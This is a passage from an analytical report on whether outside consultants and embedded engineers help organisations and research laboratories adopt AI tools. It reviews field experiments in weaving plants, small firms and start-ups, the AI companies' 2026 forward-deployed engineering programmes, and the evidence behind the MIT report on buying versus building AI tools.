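| Vague research questions | Agents produce many results that settle nothing | Senior researchers, whom an engineer can relieve of other work; perhaps later models |
| Too few instruments or too little computing | Untested hypotheses pile up | Funders, or the head of the group by changing the budget |
| Data held by others | A finished analysis script waits for a dataset | The data's owners |
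| Slow approvals and peer review | Months pass between a result and its release | Committees, regulators and journals |
| Biological time | Cells, crystals and animals grow at their own pace | Nobody, except by choosing questions that need fewer experiments |

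## Studies of outside advice: what consulting changes

A research group whose members do not know what coding agents can do, or who still check every result by hand, could hire someone to help. Advisers' past clients are a poor guide to whether this works, because organisations that pay for advice may be richer, more ambitious or in deeper trouble than others. Several economists have therefore given free help to randomly chosen firms. Nearly all were factories and small businesses working without AI, but in one recent experiment the advice was about AI.

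### Free consultants in Indian weaving plants

*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial from 2008 to 2010 in which a global consulting company worked with 28 plants in 17 Indian firms that made cotton cloth. The consultants diagnosed problems at every plant and recommended changes such as daily quality meetings, formal monitoring and clearly defined roles. They then stayed at some plants, which the researchers had picked at random, to help carry out the changes. The other plants received only the diagnosis, so the trial compares advice alone with advice plus practical help.

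*Does Management Matter?* (2013), by Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, found that consulting raised productivity by 17% in the first year and that the firms had opened more plants within three years. Innovation Growth Lab, which summarises business experiments, adds that defects fell by about a third, stocks fell by about a sixth and annual profits rose by about $325,000. The consultants charged the researchers a reduced rate of $75,000 for each plant they helped and $20,000 for each plant they only diagnosed. They estimated that a paying client would have spent around $250,000. At that price, the work would have paid for itself in about nine months.

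The size of the productivity gain is uncertain because the trial was so small. It was 11% in Bloom and colleagues' 2011 draft, well below the published figure. Both versions report a gain.

Plants that received only the diagnosis typically did not adopt the more complex practices, even though the consultants had recommended them. Bloom and colleagues nevertheless concluded in the NBER paper *Does Management Matter?* that the main barrier was a lack of information, because firms had often not heard of the practices or did not see how much they could gain from them. The two findings are compatible if owners doubt that a recommended practice will work in their own plants until they see defects start to fall.

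Many AI projects stop at the stage those plants reached. *Adopt-an-AI-Researcher* (2026) describes six weeks that outside AI researchers spent at an energy company, where they found 41 possible uses for AI, ranked the categories and built two demonstrations. The company could start with the uses for which its data were ready, even if staff had asked for others more often. The study did not measure any effect on the company's work, so it shows only that outsiders can list possible uses quickly. The Indian result suggests that companies will do the easy items on such a list but will need someone to stay and help with the hard ones.

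### What was left after nine years

Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) went back to the weaving firms nine years after the experiment, which is rare in this field. The plants that had received help had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but they were still well ahead of the plants that had received only a diagnosis. The diagnosis-only plants had nine years to act on the recommendations, so for some practices the help did more than bring forward a change that was coming anyway.

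The firms most often blamed the losses on managers leaving and directors lacking time. Practices had spread widely between plants of the same firm, but hardly at all between firms. Plants in one firm share directors, who can order a change everywhere, while a competitor has to notice the change and copy it. University laboratories are more like separate firms because each has its own head, so an engineer who reorganises one laboratory's data cannot expect the laboratory next door to follow.

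The evidence on long-run productivity is weaker. Innovation Growth Lab reports that the plants ended up with about 27% more looms per employee, after cutting staff by a quarter. But Bloom and colleagues note in their 2018 brief that neither the rise in looms nor the fall in workers was statistically significant.

### Smaller gains in richer countries

A Mexican trial tested whether the Indian result holds for smaller firms. Bruhn, Karlan and Schoar describe it in *The Impact of Consulting Services on Small and Medium Enterprises* (2018). They offered a year of subsidised consulting to a randomly chosen group from 432 businesses. The firms changed most in marketing, accounting and long-term planning. *What Does Consulting Do?* (Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer, 2025) puts the gain in productivity-related measures at about 27%. Social security records showed that the firms' workforces were still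 more than 50% larger five years later.

Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer then studied a rich country, Belgium, using tax records. Firms there must report how much they sell to each business customer every year, so the records show who hired the ten largest strategy consultancies between 2002 and 2023. The study concentrates on 296 firms whose spending on these consultancies jumped to at least €50,000 and at least three times its recent average. They typically spent about €600,000 that year, or 3% of their wage bill. Fewer than 40% were still buying consulting a year later.

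Over the five years from when the consultants started work, value added per worker (sales minus purchased inputs, divided by staff) averaged 3.6% higher at the firms that hired them than at comparable firms. The estimate is uncertain, with a range from almost nothing to about 7%. The effect grew over time, although most of the consultants left within a year. Bijnens and colleagues suggest that this was because reorganising was costly at first or because firms needed time to learn.

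The gain in output per worker came from about 1% more output and about 2.5% fewer workers, though neither change is statistically distinguishable from zero. A research department that lost staff and published the same number of papers would also raise its output per person, but few heads of department would pay €600,000 for that.

The Belgian results are weaker evidence than the Indian and Mexican ones because consultants were not randomly assigned to firms. Bijnens and colleagues compared each client with a weighted mix of firms that never hired these consultancies, choosing the weights so that the mix had followed the same path as the client in earlier years. This removes differences that were already visible. But if a new chief executive arrives, hires consultants and also replaces half of the management team, the estimated effect of consulting includes the effects of the other changes.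 The comparison also leaves out firms that closed during the next four years.

The gains were larger at firms that started out smaller, less productive and less profitable. Among the larger firms, revenue if anything fell. This pattern, along with productivity gains of 3.6% in Belgium and 17% or more in India and Mexico, suggests that advice helps most where an organisation is far from good practice. The comparison between countries is rough because the studies measured productivity differently, but it agrees with the economic models of AI, in which outsiders can bring a group closer to its ceiling but can hardly raise it.

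### The sceptics' case

Economists have three accounts of what consultants do. In the first, consultants spread knowledge of practices that work, and clients become more productive. In the second, they lend legitimacy to a decision managers have already made, such as closing a plant, so that staff and shareholders resist it less. In the third, they help shift income, for example from workers to managers and owners. One project can fit more than one account. Bijnens and colleagues asked 70 academics who study management and productivity, and 37 current or former consultants, whether they agreed with each account.

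| What consultants do | Academics who agreed | Consultants who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Raise productivity and help firms grow | 51% | 79% |
| Lend legitimacy to hard decisions | 64% | 52% |
| Cut costs and shift income to managers and owners | 45% | 10% |

The Belgian records are evidence against the idea that consultants mainly shift income away from workers. Average wages at client firms rose by 2.7%, workers' share of income did not fall, and profits did not clearly rise. Dismissals increased slightly. Some of the wage increase could come from changes in staffing, since average pay also rises when a firm loses lower-paid workers.

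The records are less informative about managers, because Belgian executives usually invoice their firm through their own company, so their pay does not appear in the wage bill. Client firms bought more services after the consultants came, even excluding the consulting itself. Most of the increase is probably ordinary outsourcing, but higher executive pay would be hard to distinguish from it in these data.

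The legitimacy account is harder to test with tax records, because a good merger raises productivity whether the consultants thought of it or the director already wanted it and hired them to recommend it. The Indian trial is better evidence because the researchers approached the firms and chose at random which ones would get help, so the owners had not hired consultants to approve a plan. The plants that got help still improved, which only the knowledge account explains well.

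Consultants can also help by lending legitimacy to an idea. One consultant told Bijnens and colleagues that the recommendations are often ideas that someone inside the firm already has, and that the outsider's contribution is to present them coherently to the people who decide. For example, a doctoral student may have known for a year that the laboratory group should reorganise its data. An outside adviser who says the same thing to the head of the group brings no new knowledge but may still end the delay, though it would be cheaper for the head to ask the student.

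Consultants also overestimated their own effect, predicting larger gains in revenue and operational efficiency than the Belgian data support, while the academics' average forecasts were mostly within the range of the results. Many projects have no formal measure of success, so consultants seldom get feedback that would correct their forecasts. A group that hires an adviser should write down beforehand what it expects to change and by when.

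### A few hours of advice for very small businesses

A research group cannot spend €600,000 on advice, and the nearest evidence for small budgets comes from public programmes. *The Impact of Publicly Funded Small Business Advisory Services* (Kaplan and Raimondi, 2026) covers a network of advice centres in Northern California that served almost 89,000 businesses from 2006 to 2023. The median client had 1.5 employees and annual revenue of about $18,200, and met an adviser for two hours a year. Many clients were individuals starting a business, often without management experience.

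Keen owners seek more advice and also do better, so Kaplan and Raimondi looked for changes in advice that the owners had not chosen. Advice centres opened, closed and moved, mostly because of funding and leases, which changed how far clients were from their advisers. When a centre was 20 miles closer, a client received about nine more minutes of advice a year. From these small changes, Kaplan and Raimondi estimated that each extra hour of advice raises a client's yearly revenue by 3.6–5.2%, or $655–946 for the median client, and employment by 1.6–2.9%.

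They consider the programme cost-effective, since an adviser's hour costs $230.60. However, an hour with a client costs about $320 once the adviser's preparation time is counted. The client would also have to keep between a third and a half of the extra revenue as profit for the gain to cover the cost within a year. If the effect lasts several years, the gain might well cover the cost.

The estimate is shaky because it extrapolates from minutes to hours, and because the centres recorded most clients' revenue only once, so Kaplan and Raimondi had to use averages for each industry, county and year. A simple comparison that did not use the changes in distance gave a gain of about 0.7% per hour, which could easily be zero. Kaplan and Raimondi also cite a large randomised trial of free entrepreneurship training in the United States, which found little lasting improvement in performance. An hour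 of advice may help a sole trader who has never kept accounts a lot, but that is little evidence of how much it would help a laboratory with twelve trained scientists.

The effect of distance does apply to research groups. Distance reduced the use of advice even in cities, where about 80% of meetings were online, and reduced it more than twice as much in rural areas. People apparently consult an adviser more when the adviser is nearby, so an institute that shares one engineer among 20 laboratories should probably put the engineer's desk near them.

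### When a better tool costs workers their pay

In all these cases, owners who accepted the advice could act on it. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2017) shows what happens when the people who have to use a new tool would lose by it. The study took place in Sialkot, a Pakistani city that makes footballs, where workers cut panels out of sheets of synthetic leather. The researchers invented a cutting tool that wasted less material and gave it free to a random group of manufacturers. Nearly all the manufacturers stood to gain from the tool, yet 15 months later very few were using it.

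The firms paid their cutters and printers by the piece. The new tool slowed these workers down, at least at first, and so cut their pay, while the savings on leather went to the owner. Atkin and colleagues found that workers resisted in several ways, and some told the owner that the tool was no good. In a second experiment, the researchers went back to firms that already had the tool and, in some of them, offered one cutter and one printer about a month's earnings to show, in front of the owner, that they could use it well. Adoption rose significantly in the firms where the workers got this offer.

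The payment covered the workers' loss, and the demonstration gave the owner information the workers had withheld. Together they cost little compared with what a firm could save on leather. More training or a better tool would have achieved much less, because the cutters already knew how to cut and the tool already worked.

An adviser who interviewed only the owners would have reported that the technology was not mature enough. Of the North Carolina firms without plans for AI, 13% gave the same reason, and some of them may be right. But managers usually learn about a tool from the staff who would have to use it, and the staff may have good reasons to be unenthusiastic. Someone whose position in a laboratory depends on being the only person who understands an analysis gains nothing by making it readable to an AI agent, and a doctoral student who spends a month documenting the group's scripts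 has a month less for the thesis.

Removing barriers like these takes authority but little expertise. The head of the group can make the student an author on papers that use the documented scripts, or promise the analyst that the time saved will go to the analyst's own project. A visiting engineer can notice the conflict, and may hear about it before the head does, but cannot offer authorship or promotion. Without such a promise from the head, an engineer who installs a tool may find it unused a year later, as the researchers did in Sialkot.

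### Showing start-ups where to use AI

The most direct test of outside advice on AI is *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026), a field experiment with 515 start-ups in an online training programme that the business school INSEAD ran from September 2025. About half of the start-ups had launched a product, a third had revenue, and the median team had four people.

Buteau reports in *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* that every company received about $25,000 in credits for AI services, access to leading models, and three hours of technical training a week. The two groups differed only in the content of a weekly one-hour workshop. A random 255 companies studied how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, while the other 260 studied standard topics for new businesses, such as defining a typical customer and testing an idea before building it.

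In one of the cases, the company FazeShift had automated the collection of customers' payments. Clerks had been copying data between a spreadsheet, accounting software and a bank's website in an eight-step process. An assistant that wrote the clerks' emails would have sped up one step, but FazeShift had AI do the whole sequence and left only the exceptions to people. The chain model of AI work favours this kind of redesign. Nielsen reports in *Redesigning Workflows for AI* that the workshops used diagrams of each process before and after AI.

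The companies in these workshops found 8.8 uses for AI on average, 44% more than the 6.1 in the other group. Both groups used AI about equally for research, writing and sales messages. The extra uses were mostly in product development, strategy and automating the companies' own operations. The companies in the AI workshops also completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue.

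The workshops addressed what Kim and colleagues call the "mapping problem", the search for where and how AI creates value in a firm's production. Both groups had the same models, money and technical training over the same weeks, so better models or access cannot explain the measurable difference that about ten hours of well-chosen examples made. This is what one would expect if the shortage is in deployment, and it is hard to reconcile with Patel's view that advisers can achieve little until models improve.

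#### How far to trust the revenue figure

The 1.9-fold rise in revenue needs more caution than the other results. *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025), the plan that Kim and colleagues registered when the experiment began, listed revenue as a secondary outcome. The main outcomes were the number of AI uses, an index of progress (a launched product, customers, revenue and investment) and survival after six months. The gains in revenue were largest among the top tenth of companies, and a few companies can produce a rise of this size. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, ten earn $10,000 each and the others nothing. If a second group had the same results except that two more companies earned $45,000 each, its revenue would be 1.9 times as high, although 98 of its 100 companies had done no better.

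That is an extreme case, but the rise in paying customers shows that more than a handful of companies benefited. Nielsen also notes that the gains did not go mainly to companies that started ahead. A funder of such workshops for research groups should therefore include many groups, because nobody can tell beforehand which few will gain most.

Kim and colleagues also estimated that each additional use of AI raised revenue by 26%. Compounded over the 2.7 extra uses, that gives a factor of 1.9, so the estimate is the main result expressed per use. It assumes that the workshops helped only by increasing the number of uses, but they may also have led companies to better uses or made founders more ambitious.

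The companies reported much of the data themselves, and those in the AI workshops knew that their teachers hoped they would use AI more. This probably inflated the count of AI uses more than the figures for customers and revenue. Companies in the AI workshops also said they needed 39.5% less outside investment. AI may have made growth cheaper, but one of the case studies was about a company that had used AI to put off raising money, so the founders may have been repeating what they were taught.

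The gap in revenue also depends on what the comparison group was taught. *Learning to Quit?* (Bailey, Fehder and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial with 553 science and technology start-ups in the United States, found that standard business training can make founders more cautious. Start-ups that received short, intensive training were more likely to close, and closed sooner, but the survivors were more likely to raise money. If the standard workshops in Kim and colleagues' experiment persuaded some founders to test their ideas for longer before selling anything, that delay explains part of the gap. Ten weeks is too short to tell whether the cautious companies will catch up.

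Another reason Bailey and colleagues' result is useful to research groups is that, at Anthropic and in some groups outside AI companies, the constraint has moved from carrying out ideas to choosing between them. An adviser who persuades a group to drop a weak project early may save it more time than one who speeds the project up.

#### From start-ups to laboratories

The start-ups most resemble small research groups whose head decides how the work is done. A team of four founders can change its whole process in a week, with no old systems or approval committees to slow it down. A laboratory that works with patient data has less freedom to change its pipeline, however many examples it has seen.

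The workshops also increased only internal work, such as building products and financial models, and not sales calls or investor meetings. A laboratory's equivalent of those meetings is work that depends on other people or on physical processes, such as experiments, data requests and peer review. The benefit for a laboratory should therefore be closer to the 12% increase in tasks than to the doubled revenue.

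The cost is attractive because one workshop can serve dozens of groups at once. But the companies also spent three hours a week on technical training, and free access alone did not lead the social scientists in Anthropic's trial to produce more papers. No trial has yet given research groups access, training and examples together.

### Advice about tools that keep changing

Most of the practices in these trials were well established. A daily quality meeting works as well in its ninth year as in its first, so an Indian owner could expect to benefit from the help for as long as managers kept holding the meetings. Advice on AI can become outdated when the next model is released, and an organisation may then have to pay for help again.

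Whether the help pays for itself depends on how long the gain lasts. With the Indian figures, a plant that paid the full $250,000 and gained $325,000 a year would be well ahead if the gain lasted several years, $75,000 ahead if it lasted one year, and about $90,000 behind if it lasted six months. A group that buys advice on AI should therefore look for projects that pay back within a few months, and treat any later gains as a bonus.

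New AI workflows are fairly easy to try, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of how people use OpenAI's coding agent. If so, a group can try three ways of working in a month and keep the best one. An adviser then adds less by knowing the answer and more by making sure the group runs the comparison.

The Indian consultants could also rely on decades of experience with practices that had worked in other factories, whereas nobody has that much experience with AI agents. An adviser may have seen how twenty other clients work, which no single laboratory has, but an enthusiastic doctoral student may know the newest tools better. For AI, the adviser's advantage is knowing how other groups have rearranged their work, which is also what the start-ups learned.

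Some effects of the Indian help outlasted the specific practices it introduced. According to Innovation Growth Lab, seven years after the consultants left, firms that had received the full help were more likely to be using consultants and had better practices in areas the trial had not covered, such as marketing. The firms may have learned how to look for improvements, or that outside help was worth paying for. For a group using AI, the equivalent would be a routine of rerunning its own test tasks at each new model release, which stays useful when the tools change.

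Staff turnover threatens the gains from outside advice more than new AI models do. In India, practices disappeared when managers left, and most members of a university laboratory leave every few years as students graduate and short contracts end. If the adviser works only with a final-year student, the laboratory will lose most of what it paid for within months. The adviser should work with someone on a permanent contract, if there is one, and leave written instructions that a newcomer can follow without help.

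## Case reports of embedded engineers

The Indian weaving plants improved most where the consultants stayed to help carry out their recommendations. Embedded engineers also stay to help with implementation, and they write the software. There is much less evidence on them than on consulting. Nearly every published result comes from a company that sells the service, and there seem to be no randomised trials.

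### From Palantir to the AI companies

The job title "forward-deployed engineer" comes from Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to governments and large firms. *Forward-deployed engineer* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, dates the title to 2007, while the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz dates it to 2011. Palantir was certainly using it by June 2011, when Kellblog published *Why Palantir Makes My Head Hurt*. The blogger did not accept that these engineers differed from ordinary technical consultants, but thought the title would help Palantir recruit better people.

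Palantir first sold to spy agencies and the military, and its staff sometimes had to wait weeks for security clearance before they could show the product at all. Embedding an engineer with the customer solved both the access problem and the technical one. Product engineers ("Devs") built one capability for many customers, while embedded engineers ("Deltas") built many capabilities for one customer. Orosz (2025) reports in *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* that Palantir had more Deltas than software engineers until 2016. That year it launched Foundry, a general platform that absorbed much of what the Deltas had built for single clients, and many Deltas moved back to product development.

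An embedded engineer therefore builds a working system for the client and helps the vendor learn what its product lacks. OpenAI set up a team of embedded engineers in early 2025. They write code directly on the customer's systems, which OpenAI's other technical advisers rarely do.

### What happens in an engagement

Providers describe much the same steps, each of which removes a different barrier. The biology laboratory with scripts on twelve laptops can serve as an example client.

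The engineer begins by choosing a workflow. A typical engagement with OpenAI's deployment business starts with a short diagnosis of where AI could create the most value, after which the client's leaders and staff help to pick a few priorities (OpenAI, 2026). The taxi company Uber tried a version with its own staff, sending 30 engineers to watch colleagues in finance, legal and human resources for two weeks at a time, because process diagrams do not show how people really work, according to Forrester's *Forward-Deployed Engineers Are The Training Wheels For AI Reinvention*. In the laboratory, a few days of watching might reveal that three members spend every Monday sorting microscope images by hand. This step removes the barrier of not knowing what the tools could do, which the start-up workshops also addressed.

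Next, the tool needs access to the data. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, builds what it calls a semantic layer, a structured description of what a client's data mean and how they fit together, which AI agents consult before they act. For the laboratory, this would be a catalogue of which folder holds which experiment and what the column headings mean. An engineer can write it once the head of the laboratory gives permission, though the university may also have to approve any use of confidential data. TechTarget's *The rise of the AI forward-deployed engineer* cites an analyst, Rebecca Wettemann, who has seen embedded engineers get stuck at this point because the client had not decided who is responsible for the system's mistakes.

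Embedded engineers test a system as they build it. According to *Forward deployed engineers* (Nazarova, 2026), OpenAI's engineers agree on tests with the customer and deliver the system when it passes them. Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, checks a sample of real conversations and turns each mistake into a test that runs before every release. The laboratory could use 200 images that two members have already sorted, and require the tool to agree with them as often as they agree with each other. Such a test reduces the time members spend checking and gives them a stated reason to trust the tool. It should include blurred and badly stained images, because TechTarget's interviewees blame many failures on moving to real conditions after a pilot that used tidy data under close supervision.

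The laboratory then has to change the work around the tool. If members still look at every image, they save little time, like the data scientist who kept three checks when one would do. The head of the laboratory has to decide which doubtful images go to a person, who that person is, and how the three members will spend their Mondays. The engineer can propose answers and build the screen for reviewing the doubtful images.

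Handing the system over to the client's staff protects the gain after the embedded engineer leaves. Amazon describes a process in which the client's engineers first watch, then build alongside the visiting engineers, and finally run the system alone, with written instructions and documentation to refer to. Many laboratories have no engineers who could do this. For them, a simpler system that a biologist can repair may be more useful than a better one that needs an engineer.

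Bensinger (2026) reports in *Amazon’s AWS commits $1 billion toward new unit for embedded AI engineers* that Amazon aims for its embedded engineers to finish in 45 days. Rijo reports that the usual team has five or six engineers, whereas Bensinger reports that Amazon sends five or six teams. Forty-five days is short for steps that depend on the client's committees, so a client would do well to settle permissions before the team arrives.

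### Four companies commit $9 billion

By Forrester's count, four companies committed about $9 billion between early May and mid-July 2026 to putting engineers inside their customers' organisations. OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft announced their own amounts, and the amount for Anthropic comes from Forrester.

| Company | Programme | Announced | Commitment | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Services company with three investment firms, now called Ode with Anthropic | 4 May | $1.5 billion | No figure in the announcement |
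| OpenAI | OpenAI Deployment Company | 11 May | Over $4 billion | About 150 at the start, later hundreds |
| Amazon | AWS Forward Deployed Engineering | 30 June | $1 billion | No figure in the announcement |
| Microsoft | Microsoft Frontier Company | 2 July | $2.5 billion | 6,000 |

OpenAI got its first 150 engineers and deployment specialists by agreeing to buy Tomoro, a consultancy whose clients include Tesco and Virgin Atlantic. A second purchase, of Northslope, took the number of engineers into the hundreds, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026). Anthropic's venture is for mid-sized organisations, such as community banks and regional health systems, that cannot staff such projects themselves. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) gives the example of a network of medical practices, where engineers would work with clinicians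 to build tools for documentation, medical coding and insurance approvals.

Microsoft says its Frontier Company goes beyond forward-deployed engineering. But Directions on Microsoft (2026), which follows Microsoft on behalf of its customers, reports that Frontier Company looks like a make-over of Microsoft's existing consulting arm, that its budget may consist of funds Microsoft had already committed, and that its 6,000 people include salespeople.

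OpenAI's choice of partners affects how much its engineers can change. Investment firms that back the Deployment Company also back more than 2,000 other businesses, so some clients' owners will have the authority to reorganise the work and a stake in the supplier. This could remove a barrier that engineers cannot remove alone, but it also creates a conflict of interest. McKinsey, Bain & Company and Capgemini are investors too, so a client who asks one of them which AI supplier to choose is asking a part-owner of one of the candidates. Universities have no such owners, so change in their laboratories will still depend on the laboratory heads.

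Job advertisements suggest that the engineers are scarce. Nazarova counts over 7,300 American postings in the first nine months of 2026. Postings from January to August were more than 1,000% above the same months of 2025, while technology postings as a whole grew 13%, according to figures from the labour-market firm Lightcast in *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley* (Fore, 2026). The median advertised salary was over $188,000, about 30% more than for ordinary software engineers, and some Anthropic posts reach $400,000. In India, postings in June were nearly 19 times the number a year earlier, but the multiple had fallen to just over six by August (IANS, *India's 'Forward Deployed Engineer' job postings surge 19-fold*, 2026).

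Growth this fast usually starts from a low base, and some of it is relabelling. The head of one provider, Caylent, told a trade magazine that the easy course is to "slap an FDE title on this person". Pay is better evidence of scarcity than the number of postings, though employers may be paying more because they want more experienced people. LeadDev's *The rise of the forward-deployed engineer (FDE)* (2026) also mentions heavy travel and a risk of burnout, and a client may lose the engineer who understands its systems.

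### Results that sellers chose to publish

Amazon's announcement is typical of the published evidence. It mentions thousands of AI projects for customers over three years but gives one measured result, that the taxi company Lyft now resolves drivers' support problems 87% faster. That may well be true, but Amazon does not report how satisfied the drivers were, what the project cost or how the other projects turned out. The NFL launched new products for its fans "in just weeks", but nobody can know how long its own engineers would have taken. Microsoft claims measurable outcomes for several clients but gives no measurements. Caylent says in an interview (Haranas, 2026, *AWS Star Caylent’s FDE Push Drives Millions In AI ROI*) that its 125 embedded engineers have saved customers millions of dollars.

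Uber's figures are a little more useful, because Uber was not selling engineers. Its teams completed 16 projects in two months. The time needed to produce spending reports fell from two days to ten minutes, and the time needed to divide capital between 150 cities fell from 15 hours to 30 minutes. Forrester gives results for only these two tasks, which are probably among the best. Both are also speedups of single tasks, so the total time saved depends on how often each task is done. If one analyst made the spending report once a month, the saving would be about a tenth of that analyst's time.

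None of the four companies' announcements describes a failed engagement or what a client was doing a year after the engineers left. It is too early to know the later results of programmes that began in mid-2026. But Tomoro and Amazon's older consulting unit have had clients for long enough, and could show their value by publishing how many of those clients' systems are still running. The weaving firms lost about half of their new practices within nine years, and AI systems may well fall out of use faster because they depend on software that changes monthly.

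A contract can give the buyer some protection. Amazon charges a fixed price for agreed outcomes instead of billing by the hour, according to Constellation Research's *AWS launches forward deployed engineering unit with $1 billion investment* (2026). Forrester argues that this moves the risk of a failed integration from the client to the provider. How well it protects the client depends on the outcome the parties choose. A laboratory that pays for "an image-sorting tool in use" may get a tool that members open once a week. It would be better protected by tying payment to, for example, the number of experiments whose images members have finished analysing.

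### The MIT report on buying and building

The most quoted figure in favour of outside help comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report by Project NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It found that about 67% of projects done with an outside supplier reached deployment, against about 33% of tools that firms built themselves. Fortune (2025) overstated the gap, writing that internal projects succeed "only one-third as often", when the report's figures make it about half as often.

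The figures come from interviews with people at 52 organisations, who judged their own success by their own definitions. Challapally and colleagues warn that firms that choose partners may differ from firms that build their own tools, for example in their skill at buying technology, so the partners may not have caused the gap. The comparison is also uneven because the 67% refers to partnerships that supplied customised tools able to learn from use, while the 33% refers to internally built tools in general. The gap may therefore reflect a comparison of good purchased tools with average internal ones.

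It is unclear what the percentages measure. In the text they are success rates, but a table of the same results has the heading "% of Deployments", and its two figures, 66% and 33%, add up to almost 100%, as one would expect if two-thirds of all successful projects were partnerships. The difference matters because the firms had tried far more internal projects than partnerships. Suppose they had started 30 internal projects and 10 partnerships, and three internal projects and six partnerships had succeeded. Partnerships would then make up 67% of the successes, but their success rate would be 60%, against 10% for internal projects. Challapally and colleagues acknowledge that they lack precise data on how many projects of each kind there were, which are needed to calculate success rates.

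The report's other well-known figure, that 95% of organisations get no return from generative AI, has a similar problem, because most of the 95% never ran a pilot. According to the report's chart, 60% of organisations investigated AI tools for a specific task, 20% piloted one and 5% put one into successful use, so a quarter of the pilots succeeded. That rate is also hard to reconcile with the success rates of 33% and 67%, unless "deployment" is an easier standard than "successful use". Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) criticises the chart for leaving the sample sizes unexplained.

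Project NANDA also had something to promote, since it develops a standard that lets AI agents find and work with one another, and its report recommends such standards as the way forward. AI Realist, a newsletter, argues that the project framed the findings to support its own standard. The conclusion could still be true, because a partner who has done the same job elsewhere should fail less often. But the report doesn't establish how much less often, and it contains almost no evidence about embedded engineers in particular, since a "partnership" could be a purchase with some customisation. The researchers put projects in which a firm's own team built a tool together with a supplier in a separate category, and had too little data to give a figure for them.

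### Are the engineers covering for an unfinished product?

Critics argue that software that worked would not need an engineer on site. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches OpenAI Deployment Company, acquires Tomoro* links the rush for embedded engineers to the immaturity of AI deployments and the difficulty of managing agents. Neely (2026), in *Forward-deployed engineers expose the services core of AI (McKinsey)*, concludes that if every serious deployment needs these engineers, AI is a services business that includes some software. On this view, the client buys the product and then pays more to make it work.

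However, immature clients would create the same demand. Even with a perfect product, someone would have to write the laboratory's data catalogue, because the information exists only in members' heads. Comparing similar engagements as models improve could help tell the two causes apart. If the product is at fault, each release should leave the engineers with less to do, but if the client's data and routines are at fault, a new release should change little except how fast the engineers write code.

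Critics also worry that clients will come to depend on the firm that supplies the engineers. An engineer from a platform vendor will naturally build on that platform. Forrester points out that leaving becomes more expensive as the client's data, workflows and know-how collect around it. One financial executive told Challapally and colleagues that after training a system to understand the firm's work, "the switching costs become prohibitive". Amazon puts the semantic layer in the client's own account, so the engineers don't control it, but it stays on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft promises clients a choice of models, but on Microsoft's platform. Nazarova, whose company rents engineers to AI start-ups, warns those start-ups that a hired firm can take its methods away with it. The same could happen to the organisation where the engineers work.

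The usual reply is that the need is temporary. Forrester compares the engineers to training wheels and expects large organisations to employ their own within a few years, as Uber already does. Wettemann also expects clients to rely less on vendors' teams as their own expertise grows. Andrew Jensen told TechTarget that the engineers may be temporary but the need they meet is permanent, though he runs a deployment firm and has a commercial interest in that view.

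As Palantir's Foundry product matured, it took over much of the Deltas' work and reduced the need for them. Palantir was still advertising about four dozen such posts ten years later, but the company had grown enormously in the meantime, and each new client brings its own old systems. The industry will probably need embedded engineers as long as there are new clients and new kinds of AI, but any one client can stop needing them if someone on its staff learns to do the job.

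A client can check this before the engineers leave by asking its own staff to add a feature without help, and asking the engineers to show that the system also passes its tests with another company's model. If either attempt fails, the client depends on the engineers or on one company's model, though it may still decide that the system is worth it.

### Deployment costs and the early gains

Clients pay for deployment before they benefit. In their May 2026 research note, *AI Deployment and Productivity*, Nomura and Tatsumi argue that these costs may absorb part of the early gains from AI. In their account, firms spend heavily on connecting systems, redesigning approvals and monitoring the results, so the economy as a whole shows little improvement at first. Later deployments become cheaper as firms learn and record what they have learned. Koji Nomura is an economist at Keio University in Tokyo,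 and Naoki Tatsumi works for Accenture, a consultancy that sells deployment services. The note proposes a mechanism but offers no new data.

Nomura and Tatsumi's most useful point is that productivity can look too high when accounts miss some of the work that goes into deployment. This is the opposite of the error early in a productivity J-curve, when productivity looks lower than it is. Suppose 20 researchers complete 15% more analyses while two engineers paid by the vendor work among them. Productivity has risen by 15% if we count only the researchers, but by less than 5% if we count all 22 people. The 15% figure becomes accurate only if output stays up after the engineers leave, which a case study written during the engagement cannot show.

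### University programmers and AI safety groups

Within research, universities have used embedded engineers the longest. Since around 2012, when British researchers began using the title "research software engineer", many universities have set up central groups of programmers who join a research project for weeks or months, write or repair its software, and then move to another project. The project's grant typically pays for their time.

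These engineers have some advantages over vendors' engineers. Their employer has no AI model to sell, they already have access to the university's systems, and they work close to the people who need them. Being close to an adviser made small businesses more likely to consult one. University engineers share a weakness with vendors' engineers, though. The money for maintenance ends with the grant, which can leave a laboratory with software that nobody looks after.

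Despite this long record, good measurements of what such engineers add are hard to find. Groups tend to count projects, users and publications, which indicate demand. A laboratory that sets aside grant money for an engineer already cares about its software, so it would probably have done better than other laboratories even without the engineer. The record therefore shows that research groups will pay for embedded help year after year, but not how much faster that help makes them.

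AI companies' engineers have also begun to work with research organisations. The Allen Institute, a bioscience institute in Seattle, is among the first clients of Amazon's programme, and the drug company Novo Nordisk is a client of Microsoft's. Neither announcement includes results for these clients.

One AI safety researcher who was founding a start-up offered to set up automation for AI safety organisations, teach their staff to use the latest tools, and send each organisation a monthly report on what was relevant to its work. The start-up's stated aim was to speed up alignment research at least tenfold in two years, though it had only a first prototype at the time. If Africa is right that safety groups don't have enough precise questions, no setup service will come near a tenfold speed-up, though groups that still work by hand could gain a lot.

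### When an engineer pays for a research group

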